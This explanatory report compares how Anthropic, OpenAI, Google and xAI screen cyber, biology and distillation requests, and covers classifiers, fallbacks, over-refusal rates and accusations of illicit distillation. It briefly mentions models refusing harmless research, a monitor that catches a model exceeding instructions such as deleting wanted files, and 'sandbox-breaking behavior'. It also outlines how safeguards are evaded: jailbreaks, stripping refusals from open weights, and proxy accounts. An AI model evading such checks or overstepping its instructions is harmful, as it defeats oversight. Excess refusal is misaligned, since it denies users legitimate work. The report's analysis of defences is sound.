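A narrow list works best against a novice who asks openly how to make a known weapon, but a state laboratory has experts who can break the work into questions that look like ordinary research. Anthropic cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Legitimate drug research can also look as alarming as weapons work. To develop captopril, a blood pressure medicine, scientists isolated components of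 snake venom that make blood pressure collapse.

Anthropic's main evidence for the second reason is a test with adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), small viruses used in gene therapy to carry genes into a patient's cells. Researchers change the virus's genes to make it a better carrier, but many changes stop its outer shell from assembling properly. In the test, AI models had to predict how particular changes would affect assembly. The company Dyno Therapeutics had developed the virus variants used in the test and had not published them, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

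Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they outperformed protein language models, which are AI systems specialised for work on proteins. They did so by reasoning about the biology, without the specialised tools. Predicting which changes leave a virus intact is one small part of designing a virus, whether for therapy or for harm.

The test supports a limited conclusion. Anthropic says that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, and that an AAV is a simple virus. Predicting one trait is also far from designing a dangerous virus, let alone growing it in a laboratory. But the result does show that a general model outperformed specialised ones in a field nobody had trained it for, which makes it harder to know in advance what else the model can do. That uncertainty is a reason for broad coverage while the developer learns more.

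Other results in the same post support the same conclusion. Given protein design and bioinformatics tools, Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled human operators without their help, and it produced strong candidates for drug design for 9 of 14 protein targets. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred its molecular biology ideas to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they measure benefits, but it argues that the same skills would help someone who wanted to do harm.

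A later exercise with Mythos 5.2 tested potentially risky work more directly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from the system card. Participants used the model on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold for biological risk, and thezvi agreed. The exercise is better evidence that the model saves experts time than that it produces workable plans.

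Anthropic at first sent most biology and chemistry requests on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. By early August it sent flagged requests to Opus 5 instead, and it narrowed the rules. The new classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and API on 6 August, with the cloud platforms to follow. It exempts everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, and questions from people who are learning biology. Doctors and nurses also get more help with clinical tasks.

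Fable's classifiers still restrict most professional biology research. Anthropic lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as areas in which a large fraction of requests will fall back, and it advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for biology research or drug development. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. These limits apply in the field where Anthropic expects AI to do the most good, though vetted organisations can apply for more permissive screening.

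### Coverage by model

The table shows what happens to requests on each model when the customer has turned on fallbacks. The rows for the 5.2 models describe the November release, and the other rows are based on Anthropic's documentation from September and October. "Not stated" means this material does not give the rule, so the classifiers may or may not screen the subject.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Building competing AI models | Distillation |
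|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | High-risk tasks rerouted to Opus 4.8 | Most research tasks rerouted to Opus 5 | Not stated | Screened; result of a block not stated |
| Fable 5.1 | Offensive tasks rerouted to Opus 4.8; searching source code for flaws allowed | Much dual-use research rerouted to Opus 5; everyday health questions allowed | A narrow set of tasks rerouted; target not stated | Screened; documents differ on whether a fallback follows |
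| Opus 5.5 | Offensive tasks rerouted to Opus 4.8; searching source code for flaws allowed | Dual-use research rerouted to Opus 5; everyday health questions allowed | A narrow set of tasks rerouted to Opus 5 | Attempts to extract reasoning blocked |
| Opus 5 | Same as Opus 5.5 | Allowed, apart from narrow weapons screening | Allowed | Attempts to extract reasoning blocked |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Screened; tasks not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
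| Haiku 5.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Reduced screening for vetted users, depending on their access tier | Reduced screening for vetted life-science organisations | Not stated | Not stated |

The two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, do have classifiers. Sonnet 5.5 requests can fall back to Sonnet 5, and vetted security professionals can have the model's cyber screening relaxed, which implies that it has some. Haiku 5.5 has no built-in fallback in the API, so a developer who wants a second answer has to send the request to another model using their own code or Anthropic's software kit. Matching safeguards to capability would suggest lighter screening on these models than on Opus 5.5, but the documentation does not confirm this.

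Flagged biology requests fall back to Opus 5, which can answer most of them because its own biology screening is narrow. Fable and Opus 5.5 send flagged cybersecurity requests straight to Opus 4.8, because Opus 5's classifiers would send the same kinds of request there anyway.

### Capability and coverage over time

Capability explains fairly well why coverage differs between models on sale at the same time, but not why it changes from one release to the next. The 5.1 models matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in Anthropic's cyber tests, yet Fable 5.1 allows a kind of work that Fable 5 often blocked. Similarly, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security, but thezvi reports that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.2 are similar to those on Opus 5.5.

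More precise classifiers may explain part of this, since they let a provider reduce the safety margin without missing more attacks. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, although they block far fewer requests. Its vetting programmes have also grown, so it has another way to serve people with high-risk work.

The rule on vulnerabilities probably matters as well. Because Anthropic compares Fable with other widely available models, every strong public model makes it easier to justify lighter screening on the next one. When Anthropic assessed the Amazon report, its comparison models included several of its own. Once anyone can use Opus 5 to search source code, blocking the easier part of that work on Fable achieves little. But this reasoning applies to one release at a time, and a series of releases could together add a great deal to what attackers already have,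 even if each adds only a little.

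## What do OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and open-weight developers screen?

OpenAI, Google and xAI restrict help in the same two fields as Anthropic, biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but they draw the lines in different places and handle flagged requests differently. Anthropic usually passes a flagged request to a weaker model. OpenAI did the same in early 2026, but its newer models pause the answer for a second check, then continue or block it. Google can end the conversation, and xAI's Grok 4.6 usually declines dangerous biology requests because it was trained to. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a classifier on the developer's servers offers no protection, because whoever downloads the model can run it without the classifier.

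### OpenAI's biology and chemistry rules

OpenAI ties its safeguards to the Preparedness Framework, its internal rules, which define two levels of dangerous capability. In biology, a model at the High level can give a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat. A model at the Critical level could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI says its plan for stronger biology safeguards dates from June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level. ChatGPT agent, released the next month, was the first product it treated as High.

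OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the rules for Astra, the company's strongest general model, released in September. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse the most dangerous requests. It also uses classifiers to restrict some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process.

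All three are practical laboratory work. OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is hands-on skill, which people learn in the lab and rarely write down. It expects a novice to return repeatedly with laboratory problems, so it worries more about a series of answers slipping through than about a single one.

These rules appear narrower than Anthropic's for Fable 5.2, which reroutes most biology research. Yet OpenAI ran a test much like the one Anthropic cites to justify its broad coverage, and both tests used gene-therapy virus variants from Dyno Therapeutics. Astra received 5,000 labelled examples and some software tools, then ranked 1,100 other variants. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.288 for a simple baseline built on a protein language model.

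OpenAI had chosen 0.600 as a rough sign of Critical capability. Astra also fell short in three other prediction tests that used unpublished data, so OpenAI kept it at High. Anthropic drew a more cautious conclusion from its own test. How each company treats uncertain evidence may therefore explain the difference in coverage as much as what the models can do.

### OpenAI's cyber rules

OpenAI's cyber screening began in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) quoted chief executive Sam Altman calling it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack and described the safeguards as a precaution. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and added classifiers to look for less obvious signs of an attack. OpenAI warned that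 the safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted its rules and classifiers.

Astra is the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In one supervised test, it found several unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. That browser build lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in 12 more hours. Irregular, an outside security company, saw the model break into browsers, phones and cloud databases but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

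The classifiers on the public version of Astra restrict "scaled agentic vulnerability research", in which AI agents search for flaws on a large scale, and the development of chained exploits, which combine several flaws in one attack. OpenAI gives these only as examples, so users can tell less about what is restricted than they can from Anthropic's four published categories.

The two companies also appear to use different tests for the same kind of work. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 depends partly on how well hidden a flaw is, while OpenAI's examples concern the scale of the search and the number of steps in the attack. OpenAI's examples don't seem to cover the programmer who wants to check one online shop for common flaws, but they might cover someone who sends agents through hundreds of other people's programs, even if every flaw the agents find is easy to spot.

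The restrictions greatly limit offensive work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of the tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw can be exploited, and 7.4% of the cyber red-teaming tasks. With the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders, the same model completed 92% and 76.9%, so the low figures are due to the safeguards. A penetration tester without that access would probably get little further with Astra than with Fable. The figures do not separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals.

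OpenAI's screening also depends on the account. If the company assesses an account as higher risk, it can switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most of the dual-use cyber work the model normally allows. It has trained a similar setting for biology. OpenAI can also act against an account for behavior such as repeated attempts to chain exploits.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in the family, count as High in both fields, and OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Without classifiers, both models refuse harmful requests less reliably than Astra. On a set of adversarial prompts about severe biological harm, Astra refused 98.2%, GPT-6 Sol 81.3% and GPT-6 Luna 73.0%.

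By contrast, OpenAI released its specialised GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small group of vetted customers for work such as penetration testing and exploit development, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### From rerouting to blocking at OpenAI

OpenAI's first cyber classifiers sent flagged requests to a less capable model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in April that suspicious requests in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, went to GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of an account's requests to that model until the user passed a vetting process or the measure expired.

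This is a harsh response to a mistaken flag, since it also affects work unrelated to security. OpenAI acknowledged in *Cyber Safety* that vetting would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

OpenAI introduced a different procedure for the GPT-5.6 models. According to an OpenAI help page from before Astra's release, a suspicious request or answer triggers an extra check, which can slow the response. If the answer passes, it continues; otherwise, OpenAI withholds it. A user who does not want to wait may be able to send the same request to GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without this extra check. OpenAI says that this control will not switch models silently.

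OpenAI kept account-wide checks in a milder form. After an account sends many potentially risky requests, the extra check can run on everything it sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. OpenAI also warned on its help page that activity in Codex could affect ChatGPT once the models were available there. A security engineer who spent the morning working on exploits in Codex might then wait longer for a translation in ChatGPT that afternoon. The account-wide check is temporary, but new risky activity can extend it.

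Astra keeps the two-stage topic filter of the GPT-5 models, which now also covers cybersecurity. The second stage is a reasoning model. In higher-risk uses, probes also monitor the answer as the model generates it. If they flag the answer, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check decides whether the content is harmful, then resumes the answer or blocks it.

The system card describes no automatic fallback for a blocked Astra request. The user has to rephrase the request or take it to another model. This avoids giving the user a weaker answer they might mistake for Astra's, but a legitimate user gets no answer where Anthropic's apps would usually supply one.

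When a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, one user's misuse could lead OpenAI to restrict the whole business account. The business can attach a safety identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can act against that user alone.

Besides screening for misuse by customers, OpenAI runs a separate monitor on Astra that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, for instance by deleting files the user wanted to keep. If it flags an action, users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review the action and continue, while a task running through the API stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI expects this monitor and the misuse classifiers to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

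### How often OpenAI's safeguards make mistakes

User reports give some idea of which requests OpenAI's cyber classifiers flag by mistake. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists examples from defensive work in Codex: checking how a program stores its passwords and keys, assessing a publicly known flaw in a software component, and writing a tool that feeds a program unusual input to make it crash. These are common tasks in secure programming. Such reports cannot show how often the mistakes happen, because people rarely write about requests that went through. OpenAI expected its February measures to affect only a very small share of traffic.

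SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra on biology requests with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of dangerous requests that got through fell by about half. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

SecureBio made its own list of what a model should refuse, so some of the apparent misses may be requests that OpenAI means to allow. The test also counted an answer as a refusal if it was too vague to answer the question. This makes the result more useful to researchers, because a vague answer doesn't help them, but it also means the result doesn't measure the classifiers' mistakes alone.

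OpenAI's own test of Astra without classifiers had a similar result. The model wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, twice the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, while its rate of safe responses to dual-use requests rose from 91.1% to 97.0%.

A test of practical laboratory skills suggests how screening affects working scientists. OpenAI asked Astra to find errors in laboratory procedures written by experienced biologists. Astra scored 48.4%, but would have scored 63.5% if every refusal counted as correct, so it refused at least 15% of the questions. OpenAI treats this kind of help as a possible step towards a weapon, but people in ordinary laboratories also need it when an experiment fails.

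OpenAI has also tested its complete monitoring system on examples that biology and cybersecurity specialists had checked. It chose difficult and borderline cases, so the results do not give an error rate for everyday use.

### Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, covers misuse for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google assesses its models in these areas, but the list does not show which of them its classifiers screen. Beyond misuse, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) names machine learning research as a risk area and takes an exploratory approach to models that pursue the wrong goals.

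Cyber risk rose within the Gemini 3 line. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity but stayed below its critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, ConductAtlas' summary of Google's document. Google (2026) says in its annual responsible AI report that it uses safety filters outside its models and extra instructions that steer a model in certain situations. Google also runs the cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues helped develop, though they tested the probes only on prompts.

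Google took more precautions with Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on 30 September and first offered it to vetted cyber defenders, whose feedback it planned to use to strengthen the safeguards, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. On 13 October, it released the model worldwide to paying subscribers and developers and set out its approach to safety in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

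According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the public model refuses to write exploit code or help make biological weapons, and it has three layers of protection against jailbreaks. The first examines the request in the context of the conversation. The second uses internal components to look for dangerous requests that appear harmless. The third monitors the model's reasoning and can end a conversation that becomes dangerous. The second layer sounds like a probe because it works inside the model, but the article does not use the term.

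Argon can also find flaws in software and write code to fix them. If the public version allows this freely, Google's rule is similar to Anthropic's for Fable 5.1.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon blocks more CBRN requests than earlier Gemini models. It may be catching more dangerous requests, applying wider rules or making more mistakes. The number of blocks alone is not enough to tell which, and a useful test would also have to include harmless questions from chemists and biologists. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover cyber and CBRN requests and how well they resist jailbreaks.

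That is far more than Google once disclosed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay about an earlier round of models, criticized Google DeepMind's report for not stating whether the company used classifiers to block harmful answers. It also found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards were robust.

### xAI

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, names similar dangers. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), it warns that models without safeguards could make it easier to develop CBRN or cyber weapons. It trains Grok to refuse requests that would do so, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also included an assessment of harmful manipulation.

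xAI adds a filter that checks the user's input. The essay on load-bearing safeguards criticised the company for announcing filters against biological and chemical weapons without explaining what they were or how well they worked, and it doubted xAI's claim that its models refused almost all harmful requests. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) partly answered this criticism by reporting that the filter missed fewer than 10% of restricted biology requests. This false negative rate does not measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

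The same card reports how the model behaves without the filter. Grok 4.1 answered 7% of requests that break xAI's rules when it reasoned first and 5% when it did not. In a test of harmful tasks that an AI agent carries out in several steps, it complied with 14% when it reasoned first and 4% when it did not. Adding jailbreaks to the single requests lowered the answer rate to 2% or less, perhaps because the jailbreaks made the bad intent more obvious.

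LatchBio, a company that makes data software for biologists, tested Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, and several other AI systems on both ordinary biology tasks and tasks that hid a danger. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 was the best at refusing the dangerous tasks while still completing the routine ones, and the only system to score above 50% on both measures. A system can score above 50% on both and still let through many hazardous tasks or refuse many harmless ones.

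According to LatchBio, nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself, while the other models tested relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. In tasks on engineering viruses, for example, Grok helped to neutralise or deactivate a virus but not to redesign it. These refusals depended on the biological purpose of the task, which would be hard to detect with a filter that looks for dangerous subjects. LatchBio also saw no loss in Grok's performance on its other biology tests.

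Grok 4.6 may still have an input filter despite these results. A filter built to catch direct requests for restricted knowledge may miss a danger hidden in a routine task, leaving the model to detect it. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has sections on safeguards for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry.

If a developer relies on the model to refuse harmful requests, a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals may meet no second safeguard. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. However, either can block a legitimate request by mistake.

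### Meta and other developers of open-weight models

A classifier protects only the service it runs on. When someone uses a chat service run by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the request passes through the company's servers, where DeepSeek can check it, stop the answer or close the account. If the same person downloads a DeepSeek model's weights and runs them on a private computer, the request never reaches those servers.

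The download of an open-weight model normally contains only the main model. A developer could publish the classifier with it, but the person running the copy could still raise the blocking threshold or leave the classifier out. The same is true of a probe, since the model can generate answers without one.

The same limit applies to the other open-weight developers, such as Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral, and to Meta when it publishes a model's weights, as it did with Llama. When a cloud company offers one of these models, the cloud company's rules apply, so screening of the same model can range from strict to none depending on the supplier.

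Refusals that the developer has trained into a model remain in its weights when they are released, but anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. The model keeps most of its abilities. OpenAI uses "helpful-only" versions of Astra, which do not refuse in this way, to measure what the model could do if misused. Only the company and selected testers have access to such a version of a closed model, whereas anyone with the skill and equipment can try to make one from an open-weight model.

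Releasing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to correct mistakes later. Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report with a new classifier for every public user of Fable 5. A developer that finds a similar weakness in an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it cannot change or withdraw the copies people already have, or see how they use them. It has the most control before release, when it chooses what to leave out of the training data and whether to publish the weights.

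A hospital or university that runs an open-weight model can still put a classifier in front of it and set rules to suit its own work. Ready-made classifiers include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which resembles the reasoning model that screens Astra's answers, and Meta's Llama Guard. They can help an operator prevent misuse by others, but they don't stop an operator who intends to misuse the model.

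The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say OpenAI's limits put defenders at a disadvantage, even those in its vetted tier, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The argument is strong for tasks that open models do well, because the limits then block defenders without stopping attackers. It is weaker for tasks that only the most capable closed models can do, such as Astra's attack on the browser. Anthropic's rule on vulnerabilities makes a similar distinction.

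### The providers compared

The published error rates cannot be used to rank providers because they measure different things. Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of all traffic that its weapons classifiers refused, and most of that traffic had nothing to do with biology. SecureBio's figure for Astra is the share of harmless biology requests refused, which will be higher even for an equally accurate system. xAI's figure for Grok 4.1 covers restricted requests that the system missed, but not harmless requests that it blocked. A fair comparison would send the same harmless and harmful requests to every service and record whether the model or a classifier made each refusal. LatchBio's test comes closest to this, but it covers only biology.

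In the table, "not published" means we found no public statement on the point, and "not checked" means we did not review the developer's documents. In either case, the developer may still screen content.

| Provider and model | Restricted fields | Where the check happens | After a block | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; distillation | Input, and the answer as it streams | Fallback to Opus 4.8 for cyber or Opus 5 for biology, or a refusal | 0.05% of traffic refused, but only for weapons screening on Sonnet 4.5 |
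| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry | Input and answer; some answers pause for a second check | Block; automatic fallback not published | 4.7% of harmless biology requests refused in SecureBio's test |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry | Input and answer; some answers pause for a second check | Answer withheld; user may be offered GPT-5.6 Luna during the check | 1% of harmless biology requests refused in SecureBio's test |
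| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons | Input with its context, and the model's reasoning | Refusal or end of the conversation; fallback not published | Safety report includes coverage tests for both fields |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biological and chemical weapons (filter); wider rules trained into the model | Input filter, then the model itself | Refusal; fallback not published | Filter missed under 10% of restricted biology requests |
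| xAI, Grok 4.6 | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry | Mostly the model itself, in LatchBio's biology test | Refusal; fallback not published | Above 50% on both measures in LatchBio's test |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral, on their own services | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Any open-weight model run from downloaded weights | Trained refusals, unless someone removes them, plus any rules the operator adds | The model itself, plus any classifier the operator adds | Operator decides | Depends on the operator's system |

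## Why is screening for distillation different from screening for cyber and biology?

Classifiers for cybersecurity and biology look for dangerous content, but most requests in a distillation campaign are harmless ones that any customer might send, such as requests for working code, a data analysis or the solution to a puzzle. The harm that developers fear comes later, when someone trains another model on a huge number of the answers. A single exploit that gets past a cyber classifier may be enough for an attack, but someone copying a model has almost no use for just one answer. To catch distillation, a provider therefore has to look for patterns across many requests and work out who is sending them.

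### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". A developer sends the teacher a large set of tasks, saves the answers and trains the student to give similar answers to the same tasks. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the method legitimate and uses "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model without permission.

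The most valuable material for distillation is often the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. For a maths problem, the trace gives the student model the steps that the answer alone leaves out. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert assumes that traces are disproportionately effective at shaping a student model's behaviour.

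A teacher model can also help the student's developer by grading answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude do this using a marking guide. Another model can then learn from the grades by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

### Why a single request reveals so little

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt much like those it saw in these campaigns. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. A company might use the same prompt for its sales reports. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

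Some campaigns used requests from real people. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these requests would look like ordinary use to a classifier because it came from an engineer with a genuine coding problem.

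The accounts are also hard to recognise. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the companies it accuses of distillation use proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it.

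Anthropic therefore tries to trace a whole network to one organisation. It compares internet addresses, payment methods, timing and other data about the requests. In DeepSeek's case, it found accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. This analysis needs stored traffic. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic gives attacks spread over many requests as one reason for keeping data for 30 days.

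A distillation campaign needs many requests, so a provider can miss thousands of them and still stop the campaign by finding the network of accounts behind it in time. But wrongly banning an account does more harm than wrongly blocking a cyber request, because the customer loses access to the service rather than a single answer.

Account analysis can also miss companies that distill Claude from purchased transcripts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company that trains on such transcripts doesn't have to send Claude any requests, so it may have no account for Anthropic to find.

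### Two categories in Anthropic's interface

Some signs of distillation appear in the text of a single request. One is asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer, which Anthropic's interface categorizes as "reasoning_extraction". Ordinary software can trigger this category by accident.

Suppose a shop uses Claude to sort customer emails. Its prompt template has two output fields, "reasoning" and "department", because models often choose better when they write out the steps first. The shop only wants complaints to reach the right desk, but the "reasoning" field is for the kind of text a distiller would collect. Anthropic's developer guide lists fields called "reasoning", "thinking" or "trace" as common causes of these refusals, along with scratchpad sections and running logs. The wording may be in a system prompt or a tool description, so the employee who uses the tool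 may never see it.

The shop can usually solve the problem by asking the model instead to quote the deciding sentence from the email in an "evidence" field, or to explain its choice briefly. Developers who want to see how the model reasoned can have the API return a summary of the reasoning separately from the answer.

Anthropic doesn't say why it recommends no fallback for distillation, but a weaker model's reasoning is also useful to a distiller. Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, allegedly ran an extraction campaign against Opus 4.8, the model to which Fable 5 originally passed suspected distillation requests.

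The other category, "frontier_llm", covers help with building competing AI models, whether or not the user trains on Claude's answers. Anthropic describes it on its help page as a narrow set of tasks and gives three examples: systems that spread training over many machines, AI chip design, and kernels (small programs that run a basic calculation efficiently on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. The examples don't include adding a model to an app or adapting a small one on a single computer, though Anthropic warns that benign machine-learning work can also trigger the classifier.

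Anthropic's contract prohibits much more than the classifier screens for. The terms quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an online discussion, forbid customers from using the service to develop competing products, including by training AI models. One participant joked about having used Claude to adapt a version of Meta's Llama. That might violate the terms if they are read broadly, but it does not clearly match any of the three examples on the help page.

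### The accusations of 2026

American companies suspected distillation before 2026. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about distillation to a US House committee. The company claimed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models for this purpose, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. It also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers, Taipei Times (2026) reported. The published accounts of the memo don't give the number of requests.

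On the same day, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It named no company, but Google (2026) attributes such attempts to private companies all over the world, so the practice is probably not confined to China.

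Anthropic has published the most figures. It accused three Chinese companies in February and seven in September. The last column of the table shows each September figure divided by the length of the period it covers, assuming "between May and July" means all three months.

| Company | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September | September average per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
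| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | Not given |
| SenseTime | Not accused | Not given | Not given |

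The periods differ so much that comparing the totals is misleading. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The totals also cannot be added to an earlier claim about Alibaba, because the period it covers overlaps with the one in the table. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June of nearly 29 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

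An exchange is one request with its answer, and not every exchange became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude's answers to serve their own customers. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. The exchange counts are better evidence of how heavily these companies used Claude than of how much their models learned from it.

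Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms in some of the February cases. But outsiders cannot inspect the account data, and Lambert wrote in June that Anthropic's claims were not transparent enough to be fully believable. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) made the related complaint that Google's report on threats to its own products casts the company as both victim and hero.

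The US government has since backed the main accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes their view that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them.

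The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, which is much harder to establish than the existence of the campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole relies on distillation.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the figure of 151 million, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). But a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the September allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The embassy had dismissed a similar White House claim in April as "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged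 in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes a fuller reply from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. The method is widely used, as Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't answer the allegations of fake accounts, stolen payment cards and secretly forwarded customer data.

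### Making a model harder to copy

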